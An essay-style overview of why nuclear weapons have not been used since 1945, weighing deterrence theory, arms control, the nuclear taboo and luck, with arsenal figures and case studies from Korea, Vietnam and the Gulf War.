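# Whether Humanity Survived the Nuclear Age Through Design or Luck

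## What is to be explained, and what design and luck mean here

On 6 and 9 August 1945, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, but nobody has used one in war since. The security scholar Austin Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, calls the period, including its crises and close calls, "an era of nuclear peace". People who study it have never agreed on why it has lasted. Some credit arrangements that governments made deliberately. Others think that those arrangements failed more than once and that the world was lucky to avoid nuclear war.

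### Three things that did not happen

"Survival" covers three separate outcomes. Since Nagasaki, no government has deliberately used a nuclear weapon in war, the great powers have not fought an all-out war against each other, and no accident or unauthorized act has caused a nuclear explosion.

A cause that explains one of these may not explain another. Fear of retaliation may well stop a government from ordering a strike, but it has no effect on a bomb that falls out of a burning aircraft. A permissive action link (a coded lock on the weapon) can stop a thief or a mutinous officer, but not a president who has decided to fire. The great powers might also have avoided war with each other for reasons that had little to do with the bomb, in which case nuclear deterrence would deserve less credit for that peace than it usually gets.

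The outcomes are also hard to define precisely. Deliberate non-use includes restraint towards enemies without nuclear weapons. The United States lost a long war in Vietnam without using them, although North Vietnam could not have retaliated with its own. The absence of great-power war is known as the "long peace", a term from the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who knew it would sound odd. In a passage that E-International Relations quotes, he conceded that the same years had seen "a whole series of protracted and devastating limited wars". He meant only stability among the great powers. Even this narrower definition leaves unclear cases. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea, before China had the bomb. In 1999 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought in the mountains around Kargil in Kashmir, a war that *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) analyses alongside the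 Cuban Missile Crisis. So when the political scientist Nuno Monteiro writes, in the University of Chicago Magazine's *The nuclear gamble*, that no two nuclear powers have ever fought a major war, his claim depends heavily on what counts as "major".

There have been many accidents involving nuclear weapons, but none has ended in a nuclear explosion. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that these accidents led Congress to restrict military training, and that the US Air Force may no longer fly training missions with real nuclear weapons.

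### Weapons, warning and the order to fire

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting the heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium in a chain reaction. A thermonuclear bomb (the hydrogen bomb) uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, which allows far bigger explosions. A bomb's explosive energy is usually measured in kilotons, each equal to a thousand tons of TNT. Dumbacher puts the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs at 16 and 21 kilotons, and the warheads in today's American weapons at 8 to 475 kilotons or more.

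The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists' running tally, *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). About 12,187 remained at the start of 2026. Most of the decline came in the 1990s, and the total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. Stockpiles for military use are growing again. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that they contain 9,745 warheads, about 130 more than a year earlier.

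| State | Warheads for military use, early 2026 | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

These are the estimates of Kristensen and colleagues. The American figure rests on official releases; several of the others are rough.

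Bombers take hours to reach a distant target and can turn back on the way, but a ballistic missile cannot turn back once launched. An enemy can target missiles in fixed silos, while submarines at sea are very hard to find. Submarines are therefore the surest source of second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Of about 1,770 deployed American warheads, *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) puts roughly 970 on submarine missiles, 400 on land-based missiles, 300 at bomber bases and 100 at bases in Europe.

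A long-range missile from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service. A missile from a submarine close to the coast might take half that time. At shorter ranges, such as those across Cold War Europe, the flight could take about ten minutes.

In that time, American satellites and radars would first have to report the launch. They belong to a warning and command network of perhaps 250 separate systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Military leaders would then assess the report and bring the president into an emergency conference, where they would describe the apparent attack and the possible responses. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase that reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president would pick one or decide to wait. To fire, the president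 would prove their identity with codes from a card and send the order. Nobody else has to agree, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Some analysts estimate that, allowing for the time the mechanical steps take, the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

The haste comes from one option, launch on warning, which means firing missiles on sensor reports of an attack before any warhead has landed. In the Congressional Research Service's account of the dispute, critics argue that a president who had acted on one of the Cold War's false warnings would have started a global nuclear war by mistake. Defenders reply that nothing obliges a president to launch, that submarines would survive a first strike, and that a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. That reply is persuasive in calm periods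 but weaker in a crisis, when everyone in the conference already half expects an attack.

Most of the world's warheads are not on high alert. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 are on high-alert missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. China still seems to store the great majority of its warheads away from their launchers. A war that begins and escalates within half an hour is therefore mainly a danger between Russia and the United States, two of the nine nuclear-armed states.

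### Accidental, unauthorised and inadvertent war

In 2023 a United Nations research institute brought together 14 experts from the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. They discussed four ways nuclear weapons might be used. *Nuclear Risks* (Baklitskiy and Opatowski, 2024) lists these as doctrinal use (which a state's declared policy provides for), escalatory use in a crisis, unauthorised use and accidental use. The categories overlap, because a government that escalates in a crisis may be following its declared policy.

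The usual names for wars that nobody planned draw on the same distinctions. An accidental war starts with a malfunction or a slip, such as a missile launching without an order. An unauthorised war starts when someone, perhaps a rogue commander or a thief, fires without authority. In an inadvertent war, the top leaders give a genuine order to fire, but they never meant to reach that point. They give it because the conflict has escalated or because they believe a false alarm.

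Better locks and wiring help prevent accidental and unauthorised war, but not inadvertent war, because they don't block a properly authorised launch. Posen (2014), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that ordinary military operations can create pressure to use nuclear weapons even without a reckless leader. If a navy hunting enemy submarines with conventional torpedoes sinks some that carry nuclear missiles, the other side sees its means of retaliation shrinking and has to think about using what is left. Blair (1993), in *The logic of accidental nuclear war*, finds a further danger in the American and Soviet command systems, which became highly vulnerable to attack over the Cold War and came to depend on launch on warning, sensors of questionable reliability and the delegation of launch authority. Relying on these made sense as insurance against a surprise attack, but it also made it easier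 to start a war by mistake.

### Design as plan and design as habit

In the strict sense, design means that someone foresaw a danger, devised a remedy and put it in place, and that the remedy worked. Among political measures, arms control comes closest to this. Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, treats arms control as a deliberate experiment in building a new political order, which ran alongside the other great experiment of building the weapons. Diplomats negotiated bans on nuclear tests and on weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed, and later negotiated cuts in the arsenals.

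Officials arrived at much of what people credit to design by trying practices, finding them faulty and changing them. One example is the American president's sole authority over launch. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces its history. Harry Truman had played little part in planning the atomic attacks on Japan, and in August 1945 he reserved the decision on any further use for himself. The National Security Council wrote the rule down in 1948. John F. Kennedy could see no logic in it, and told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that history had given the president "this power".

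Dwight Eisenhower had meanwhile loosened the rule. Communications were slow and early warning barely existed, so in April 1956 he gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved wider instructions for certain commanders to follow if they could not reach him in time during a major attack. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to Kennedy, warned the new president that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in place. Standing orders from those years also provided for an automatic full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Lyndon Johnson revised them in October 1968, after every adviser at a meeting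 on the orders urged him to, and the last formal grant of advance authority appears to have ended in 1992. Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council official, calls the process "almost trial-and-error".

It seems fair to count this as a kind of design, because officials noticed a fault and fixed it before it killed anyone. But a correction made in 1968 cannot explain why nothing went wrong in 1961, or in the other years before the system was finished.

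Gaddis wrote, in a passage the History News Network quotes, that the postwar nations "lucked into a system of international relations" that nobody had designed. Luck here refers to how the system arose. An unplanned system can still work dependably, so a reader can accept his point and also think that the peace after 1945 was sturdy.

### Luck as poor odds and luck as lack of control

In everyday speech, luck means a good result despite bad odds, as when a roulette player bets on a single number and wins. Applied to the nuclear age, this is a claim about probability and requires some estimate of how likely disaster was. Luck can also mean a lack of control, when a good result occurs but nobody's precautions caused it. The scholar Benoît Pelopidas uses "nuclear luck" in this second sense, for good outcomes that did not result from practices of control, or that came about despite them or because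 they failed.

An outcome can be lucky in one sense but not the other. A driver who nods off for two seconds on a straight, empty road may never have been very likely to crash, but his driving did not save him. A surgeon who brings a patient through an operation that kills nine people in ten has beaten terrible odds with a great deal of skill. To show that the odds were poor, a historian has to count dangerous episodes and judge how near each came to war, whereas showing that control was missing means reconstructing a single event to find out whether the intended safeguard was what worked.

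Many cases fall between design and luck. Suppose an officer prevents a disaster by breaking procedure. The people who wrote the procedure can hardly take credit, but the outcome was not pure chance either, because the officer used judgement, possibly thanks to good training. How much luck was involved depends largely on how easily someone else might have been on duty. Governments have also not tried to remove chance altogether. Baklitskiy and Opatowski describe a degree of risk as "critical to deterrence", since a threat deters only if it might come true.

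### Four explanations

Those who credit deterrence argue that governments did not use nuclear weapons because they expected unacceptable retaliation. Others credit a nuclear taboo, a shared moral norm that made nuclear use seem illegitimate whatever the military gain, even against an enemy who could not hit back. A third group of scholars and officials credits deliberate agreements and safeguards, such as treaties, hotlines, locks and safety devices, with closing off many routes to disaster. Those who credit luck argue that some of the most dangerous moments ended well for reasons outside anyone's control.

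Most scholars think each of these explains part of the outcome, and they disagree about how much. Deudney describes a large school of thinkers who hold that deterrence makes starting a nuclear war suicidal but is unacceptably dangerous on its own, because accidents happen, reason fails and events move fast. They want arms control to make it more stable. Monteiro, in the University of Chicago Magazine, calls nuclear weapons an unparalleled force for peace but also calls their upkeep a gamble. On his account, the peace holds when leaders are rational, soldiers obey, weapons work as planned and each state reads the others' intentions correctly. Much of the disagreement about luck concerns how often one of those conditions has failed since 1945, and what kept the failure from leading to war.

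## The case that deterrence kept the peace

In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie concluded from Hiroshima that, although the main purpose of the US military had until then been to win wars, "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert ...". Later theorists of deterrence built on this idea. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald quotes the line in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of essays looking back on Robert Jervis's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Jervis and Kenneth Waltz gave the strongest statements of the view that fear of retaliation kept the peace. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Waltz even argued that a slow spread of the bomb to more countries would make war less likely.

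Waltz distinguishes deterrence from defence. Good defences discourage an attack by making it hard to carry out, while deterrence discourages it by threatening to punish the attacker, even if the defender may be unable to stop the attack. Before 1945, an army usually had to win before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a country with nuclear missiles can destroy them even while it is losing.

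### Ruin, retaliation and the size of the stakes

The argument starts from the claim that leaders can foresee the result of a nuclear war more easily than that of a conventional one. The outcome of a conventional war is hard to predict, and the losing country usually survives, so governments have often taken the risk. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in 1854 expecting an easy victory, with vague plans and little information. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 although it could win only if a string of possible but unlikely events happened. Nobody needs a close estimate of the opposing forces to see that a nuclear war would be terrible. In Waltz's view, a government that is wondering whether it would lose two cities or ten has already stopped thinking about taking the risk.

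None of this would restrain an attacker who could destroy the other side's weapons before anyone fired them. To be confident of that, he would have to know how many warheads the other side had and where each one was, and be sure that none would move or take off before his own warheads arrived. Few military advisers could promise that. Waltz notes that in 1962 the US Tactical Air Command said a strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba would certainly destroy 90% of them, but would not guarantee the rest.

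For deterrence to work, the possible loss must also outweigh what is at stake in the dispute. Waltz, following Brodie, holds that a war needs a political objective worth the losses, and he could think of none that would justify a Soviet attack on China if a few Chinese missiles might then hit Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, and perhaps Moscow. A country normally cares more about keeping its own territory than an invader cares about taking it. On this reasoning, deterrence does not work where little is at stake. Waltz argues that the United States could fight for years in Vietnam because neither superpower had a vital interest there. When Hungarians rebelled against Soviet domination in 1956, Washington assured Moscow that it would not interfere.

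The three premises fit into one inequality. Let G be what an attacker gains if nobody retaliates, L what he loses if somebody does, and p the probability of retaliation. Deterrence holds when

G < p × L

If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, the two sides are equal at p = 0.001, so any chance of retaliation above 0.1% should be enough. (Strictly, the attacker keeps the gain only if nobody retaliates, which moves the threshold to 1 in 1,001.)

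With a threshold that low, even large errors in judging the risk do little harm. Suppose the true chance of retaliation is 50% and a badly informed dictator puts it at 0.5%. His estimate is a hundred times too low, but the expected loss based on it is still five times the gain. Conventional wars leave much less room for error. If the loss from defeat would be only twice the gain from victory, a government gains on average by fighting when its chance of losing is below one in three, and a little wishful thinking can easily lower its estimate of that chance from 40% to 30%.

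The low threshold is also Waltz's answer to an old puzzle about why anyone should believe a threat to retaliate. Once a country has been attacked, it gains nothing by destroying the attacker's cities and may provoke a second blow. Waltz argues that the threat can still deter, because an attacker has to be sure that the country would not retaliate. "Uncertainty of response, not certainty, is required for deterrence," he writes. For the same reason, he thought American planners asked for far too much. Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the 1960s, had wanted the United States to be able to destroy at least a fifth of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

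### Why second-strike forces matter

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Thomas Schelling, an economist who advised the American government on nuclear strategy, used the scene to show how two countries could fight a war that neither wanted. If whoever strikes first can disarm the other, a small suspicion on each side may make both more suspicious.

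Second-strike capability removes the advantage of shooting first. If both countries can retaliate after any attack, neither gains much by hurrying, and both can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. The size of the arsenals then hardly matters. In 1981 Waltz put the American arsenal at about 10,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet one at 6,000, and thought the difference made the United States neither safer nor less safe.

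Historians and strategists disagree about how far anyone designed this arrangement. The war historian Lawrence Freedman, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (2015), writes that by the mid-1960s each superpower could clearly eliminate the other as a modern industrial state, and that this was a condition they found themselves in, not a policy they had chosen. Technology happened to favour the side that retaliates, because submarines were hard to find and missiles were hard to shoot down. Governments chose to put missiles on submarines, but nobody chose these technical conditions, so the stability of the later Cold War owed something to luck.

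The dates also limit how much second-strike stability can explain. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but mutual destruction was not plainly assured until some fifteen years later, after the worst crises over Berlin and Cuba. In the early years, Harry Truman's navy secretary, Francis Matthews, spoke publicly of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Washington and Moscow both later considered striking China's first nuclear facilities. Uncertainty about whether a few bombs would survive an attack may have been enough to hold them back, as Waltz supposes, but that is a weaker restraint than the certainty of destruction.

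Waltz himself sets two further conditions. A deterrent force must be able to survive without firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and its weapons must not be prone to accidental or unauthorised use. The superpowers' submarines comfortably met the first condition, but their land-based missiles did not, since both countries came to rely partly on launch on warning.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

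Most Cold War crises were over stakes smaller than national survival. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev pressed the Western powers to give up their position in West Berlin, he had reason to doubt an American threat to respond with all-out nuclear war, because carrying it out would have been suicidal. A Soviet threat to start such a war over the city was no more credible. If both governments understood this, it is hard to see how nuclear weapons could have influenced the dispute at all.

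Schelling's solution was for a government to threaten a risk of war when it could not credibly threaten war itself. He imagines two people in a rowing boat. One says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", and the other does not believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row. Schelling calls this brinkmanship. He describes the brink as a curved slope with uneven footing that gets steeper further down. Someone who steps onto it may slip despite his best efforts and drag down whoever is roped to him. Schelling rejects the usual picture of a cliff edge where a person can stand firmly and decide whether to jump.

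A real crisis could slip into war in many ways. Forces on alert may misread a radar signal, a local commander may act on delegated authority, or two governments may commit themselves to positions from which neither can retreat. Schelling argues that even calm, responsible governments make decisions imperfectly, and a hasty decision may depend on who happens to be in the room. Sending troops, widening a blockade or introducing a new weapon raises the danger. The other side can lower it by giving way, so these moves put pressure on that side to do so.

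He also worked out why threatening a risk of war can work better than threatening certain war. Suppose each side values the disputed prize at 1 and would lose 1,000 in a war, and there is a 5% chance that the threat fails for some unrelated reason, such as a message not getting through. A government that commits itself to certain war if the threat fails has an expected result of 0.95 minus 50, or about −49, so it would do better to make no threat. If it commits itself to a 1% chance of war instead, its expected result is 0.95 minus 0.5, or 0.45, while an opponent who defies the threat still expects to lose about 9. With these numbers, any risk between roughly 0.1% and 1.9% is large enough to deter and small enough to be worth threatening.

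The idea reached John F. Kennedy during the Berlin crisis. In July 1961, he read a paper in which Schelling argued that any use of nuclear weapons there should aim to raise the level of risk, and that destroying the target was incidental. According to Gavin, McGeorge Bundy noted on the document that it had made a "deep impression" on the president.

Brinkmanship works only if the danger of war is real, and that danger accumulates over repeated crises. Suppose that each crisis carries a 2% chance of nuclear war, independent of the others. The chance of getting through twenty crises without a war is then 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, which leaves about a 33% chance of at least one war.

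| Chance of war in each crisis | Chance of at least one war in 20 crises |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 5% | 64% |

Schelling uses the bottom row's risk as an example. He writes that a government that threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war has odds of nineteen to one of escaping it. If the government did this twenty times, it would probably not escape.

Deterrence in this form and luck can both help explain the peace. Suppose there were twenty crises, each with a 2% chance of nuclear war. Leaders might have backed down every time because they feared losing control, in which case deterrence would deserve the credit for ending each crisis. The world would still have faced a one-in-three chance of nuclear war. Avoiding war would not show that the crises had been safe, since that was the more likely outcome even with the risk. Schelling makes the point with Russian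 roulette, where surviving a single play is no reason to decide that the game isn't dangerous.

The 2% figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier inequality. If a government would lose 1,000 times as much in a war as it stood to gain from a crisis, it should stay out of any crisis with more than a 0.1% risk of war. Leaders who ran a 2% risk must have valued the potential gains far more highly, or expected the other side to give way almost at once, or had little idea how great the danger was. This gives some reason to doubt either that leaders weighed the consequences as Waltz supposes or that the Cold War's crises were as dangerous as they looked.

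Nobody knows the true figures, and Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, thinks this undermines the theory. Schelling's ideal instrument was a box with a roulette wheel inside that would set off a war with a probability known to both sides, but real crises have no such wheel. Katzenstein argues that Schelling treated the possibility of losing control as another means of control, and so left out the dangers that nobody had thought of. He allows that Schelling understood the difference between a known risk and uncertainty better than many of his followers did. Schelling says of his slope that neither the person on it nor the onlookers can be sure how great the risk is. But he also advised governments to keep the risk "within moderate limits above zero", and it is hard to see how a leader could do that without knowing roughly how great it was.

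### Mad rulers, disobedient organisations and wars that did not happen

Critics have long objected that deterrence depends on rational leaders and that some leaders are not rational. Waltz replies that it needs only leaders who want to avoid catastrophe, a much lower standard. Idi Amin of Uganda slaughtered his own people, but he stopped goading Britain when it seemed British troops might come. Even Adolf Hitler, Waltz argues, calculated realistically until 1939 and would almost surely have held back from acts that immediately threatened Germany with mass destruction. In early 1945 he apparently ordered gas warfare, but nobody carried out the order. Waltz also expects that other countries would take care not to leave a nuclear-armed dictator with nothing to lose.

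Scott Sagan, a political scientist who debated Waltz for years, answers in *Sagan Responds* that Hitler did not fear the consequences of war and by 1945 thought the German people deserved destruction. The reply about Hitler's generals is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on subordinates to disobey, which is hardly the same as deterring the ruler. Waltz is probably right about most rulers, but his claim has to hold for all of them, or at least for all who face a serious crisis. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate completely unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

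Sagan's own main objection concerns organisations. In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book he wrote with Waltz that shares the title of Waltz's paper, he grants that leaders may intend to act rationally. But armed forces carry out their decisions, and large organisations follow routines, look for information in familiar places, and contain units with their own interests. Officers learn to prefer offensive plans and decisive operations, and they tend to leave the post-war world to politicians. Sagan therefore expects them to be more open than civilians to a preventive war against a rival that is still building its first bombs. He also doubts that armed forces will reliably prevent accidents or build forces that can survive an attack. Others have developed the worry about accidents into a general theory of accidents in complex systems.

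Waltz thinks soldiers may well be more cautious than civilians because they dislike fighting under unfamiliar conditions, and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like. He adds that nuclear states have every incentive to look after their weapons, and that all have so far managed it. This doesn't answer Sagan, who accepts that states have the incentive but doubts that it reaches the people who guard the bombs and write the war plans. Bundy's warning to Kennedy about subordinate commanders suggests that this doubt was reasonable even in Washington.

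Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, also argued that a failure of deterrence need not mean the end of the world, and called the belief that it would one of two errors that have given nuclear weapons a bad name. He expected that a few "judiciously delivered" warheads would sober everyone up and bring rapid de-escalation. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review, describes this as a world of "safety nets beneath safety nets". This argument is the least convincing part of his case, because no government has ever had to stop a nuclear exchange, and because the terror that is supposed to prevent war comes largely from doubt that anyone could stop one.

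The theory can be partly checked against how governments behaved. Jervis wrote that if it was right, there would be peace between the superpowers, crises would be rare, neither side would press its advantages to the limit, and political outcomes would have little to do with who had more weapons. The peace held, but Tannenwald points out that the superpowers competed as if the number of weapons mattered. American leaders sought nuclear superiority, planned for limited nuclear wars and pursued missile defences, and in 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty that restricted such defences. Jervis knew much of this and attributed it to "conventionalization", the habit of thinking about nuclear weapons with ideas from before 1945. He may have been right that such plans made no military sense, but if officials kept reasoning this way for decades, it is harder to claim that everyone can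 see the ruin a nuclear war would bring and acts accordingly.

Showing that deterrence caused the peace is harder still, because the evidence is something that did not happen. Freedman rejects Steven Pinker and Ward Wilson's use of Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands as an example of British nuclear weapons failing to deter. Britain had not tried to deter the invasion, and the Argentine junta expected no military response. Freedman thinks the useful question is whether some wars stayed small, or never started, because nuclear weapons existed.

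Waltz argues that great powers behaved recklessly before 1945 and carefully afterwards, and were most careful where the most was at stake, as along the border between East and West in Europe. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, written during Barack Obama's presidency, he says that states with nuclear weapons have never fought one another, and calls this the only proposition about war that "has passed every test". Sagan replies that the proposition failed in 1999, when India and Pakistan fought at Kargil and over a thousand soldiers died. He adds that Pakistan's generals sent troops in because they thought their new nuclear weapons would protect them.

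Even without Kargil, the comparison has a gap. Waltz's 1981 paper names two major changes after 1945, the arrival of nuclear weapons and the division of the world between two dominant powers, and argues that both promoted peace. His comparison cannot separate their effects during the Cold War. Gavin also thinks that without nuclear weapons there would probably have been no Berlin crisis in the late 1950s and early 1960s, because the United States would have been unlikely to guarantee a city a hundred miles inside enemy territory. The bomb may have helped cause the crisis as well as kept it from becoming a war, so anyone counting the wars that deterrence prevented would also have to count the crises it created.

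## The case that a norm against use held leaders back

Fear of retaliation cannot explain why nuclear states also did not use nuclear weapons against enemies who had none. The United States fought North Vietnam and Iraq, Britain fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands, and the Soviet Union fought for years in Afghanistan, all without using the bomb. In the inequality G < p × L, p is close to zero when the opponent has no bomb and no ally willing to use one on its behalf, so even a modest military gain should have been reason enough to fire.

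Tannenwald (1999) adds related puzzles in *The Nuclear Taboo*. Countries without nuclear weapons have attacked the forces of countries that had them, as China did in Korea and Iraq did in 1991. Sweden and Switzerland did not build the bomb, although they could have and had no American guarantee of protection. Most small countries don't live in daily fear of a nuclear attack, even though they could not retaliate.

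She argues that people came to see the use of nuclear weapons as illegitimate in itself, an explanation she later expanded into a book, also called *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). In her view, the pattern of restraint makes no sense without this nuclear taboo, though she does not claim that the taboo explains all or even most of it. She also separates the taboo from the record of non-use. The taboo is a belief about what is right, so non-use alone cannot prove that it exists.

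### How a taboo could restrain a government

Most simply, a taboo can deter a president who has no moral objection to a nuclear strike, because he may still expect it to lose him allies, votes or his country's standing. A well-established taboo also affects which options officials consider. Once they sort weapons into "conventional" ones and "weapons of mass destruction", planners may stop proposing a nuclear strike even where it would work. Finally, people may come to think that a civilised country does not use nuclear weapons, so that a strike would conflict with their idea of their own nation.

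Tannenwald looked for these effects in the records of American decisions. If a taboo mattered, the records should show some officials calling nuclear use wrong, or complaining that other people thought it wrong. If only practical considerations mattered, officials should have been arguing about targets, stockpiles and the danger of a wider war. She chose wars in which American leaders had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation, because fear of mutual destruction could otherwise explain their restraint.

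She starts with August 1945, when she finds no taboo. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the atomic bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. After the firebombing of German and Japanese cities, most officials did not see using it as a new kind of act, and 80% of Americans surveyed after the war supported its use.

### Korea: a taboo that a president wanted to destroy

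When the Korean War began in June 1950, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb but could do little to threaten the United States. Harry Truman's military chiefs had practical reasons for not using the bomb. They wanted to keep their small stockpile for Europe, saw few useful targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Diplomats worried about world opinion. In November 1950 a State Department official wrote that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", and warned that an atomic attack would do far more harm to that opinion than a conventional one with the same military result.

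Tannenwald suspects that moral reluctance lay behind some of the practical objections. Generals who wanted to use the bomb were more likely to find targets for it than those who opposed its use. In March 1951 a Johns Hopkins University team reported that there were many large targets but that American forces were poorly prepared to hit them. Tannenwald attributes this partly to Truman's dislike of treating the bomb as an ordinary weapon. His restraint had limits, however, and in April 1951 General Matthew Ridgway received authority to respond with atomic weapons to a major Chinese air attack launched from outside Korea.

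President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to be free to use the atomic bomb, and his National Security Council discussed using it seven times in the spring of 1953. On 31 March he agreed with John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, that they must find some way to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". At the same meeting Dulles admitted that they could not use an atomic bomb in the present state of world opinion, a remark that stayed classified until 1996. Since both men disliked the taboo and were speaking in private, they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much it constrained them.

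The norm might not have held leaders back for long. In May 1953 the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China in case the armistice talks failed. American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions and then hit them with atomic weapons. The plan was to take effect the following year, but within weeks China agreed to terms that Washington could accept, so it is unknown whether Eisenhower would have carried it out. Tannenwald claims only that the taboo prevented a casual resort to the bomb and gained time.

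### Vietnam: the idea that officials would not discuss

McGeorge Bundy, who advised Kennedy and then Johnson on Vietnam, later thought that nuclear strikes on ports, bridges and airfields there might well have killed fewer people than the war did. He recalled that fear of Russian or Chinese nuclear retaliation had very little to do with the decision not to use the bomb.

Officials feared a conventional war with China that they might have been able to win only with nuclear weapons. This was a sound practical reason for restraint, but Tannenwald shows that officials disagreed bitterly about how large the danger was. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the danger was smaller than the politicians did, and argued in 1964 that nuclear attacks would have a far better chance than conventional ones of stopping a Chinese offensive.

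Other papers from the time contain hardly any calculation. In September 1967 a White House aide listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last was to use low-yield nuclear weapons to create a wasteland in the southern part of North Vietnam, which he marked "virtually unthinkable". In March 1968 officials and elder statesmen at a meeting called the use of atomic weapons unthinkable, apparently without discussing it. Earlier that year General William Westmoreland had set up a secret group to study nuclear options for the besieged base at Khe Sanh, but Washington shut it down for fear of a leak.

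Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, came close to testing whether a norm held officials back. In 1965 he described several hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. One would use a nuclear explosion over the battlefield to produce only conventional effects on the target. Another would use a nuclear explosion inside the United States. The planners opposed them all. Concern about civilian deaths or fallout in Vietnam does not easily explain their opposition, since these weapons would have avoided much of the usual harm. However, the story relies on the memory of Cohen, a frustrated advocate, and the planners may simply have feared setting a precedent.

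Richard Nixon had fewer scruples. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger and a few associates drew up Duck Hook, a plan for a massive assault on North Vietnam that included possible nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests that October. Tannenwald takes this as a case of a leader held back by a norm he did not share. It is weaker evidence than her material from the Johnson years, because the crowds were protesting against the whole war and might also have stopped a purely conventional Duck Hook.

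### The Gulf War: an option off the table

The 1991 war against Iraq is a weaker test of restraint, because the American-led coalition could win without nuclear weapons, but it is better evidence of what officials were prepared to consider. American and allied ships in the area carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons, and small ones could have destroyed troops or bunkers in the desert with few civilians nearby. When the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, asked about nuclear options, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that."

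In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush privately decided against nuclear retaliation even if Iraq used chemical weapons. In public, his officials kept the threat vague, a policy Secretary of State James Baker called "calculated ambiguity". Bush's decision is some of the better evidence from the Gulf War that the norm held leaders back, because many people might have excused a nuclear reply to a chemical attack.

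Tannenwald also notes that a strong stigma on one kind of weapon can make others seem acceptable. The coalition used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear bomb. It also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, which indirectly killed large numbers of civilians. A norm against nuclear weapons therefore does not necessarily make wars less destructive.

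### Reputation, precedent or plain uselessness

The political scientist T. V. Paul calls non-use a "tradition". In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), he argues that "taboo" is too strong a word for a practice that nuclear states openly plan to break in some circumstances. He thinks leaders hold back largely because a strike would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent for others. The longer the record of restraint, the more a country would harm itself by ending it. A more sceptical view is that nuclear weapons were seldom the most useful ones available. They were too destructive for most targets, might not have decided the war, and lost much of their appeal as conventional bombs became more accurate.

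The three explanations predict roughly the following.

| | Taboo | Tradition of non-use | Lack of military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| How leaders reject the bomb in private | As wrong or unthinkable, often without analysis | By weighing reputation and precedent | By weighing targets, effects and alternatives |
| If a strike offered a clear military advantage | Most would still refuse | They would refuse unless the stakes were very high | They would probably use it |
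| If another state used the bomb and suffered little for it | Revulsion might still restrain others | Restraint would weaken quickly | Little would change unless the strike had worked |

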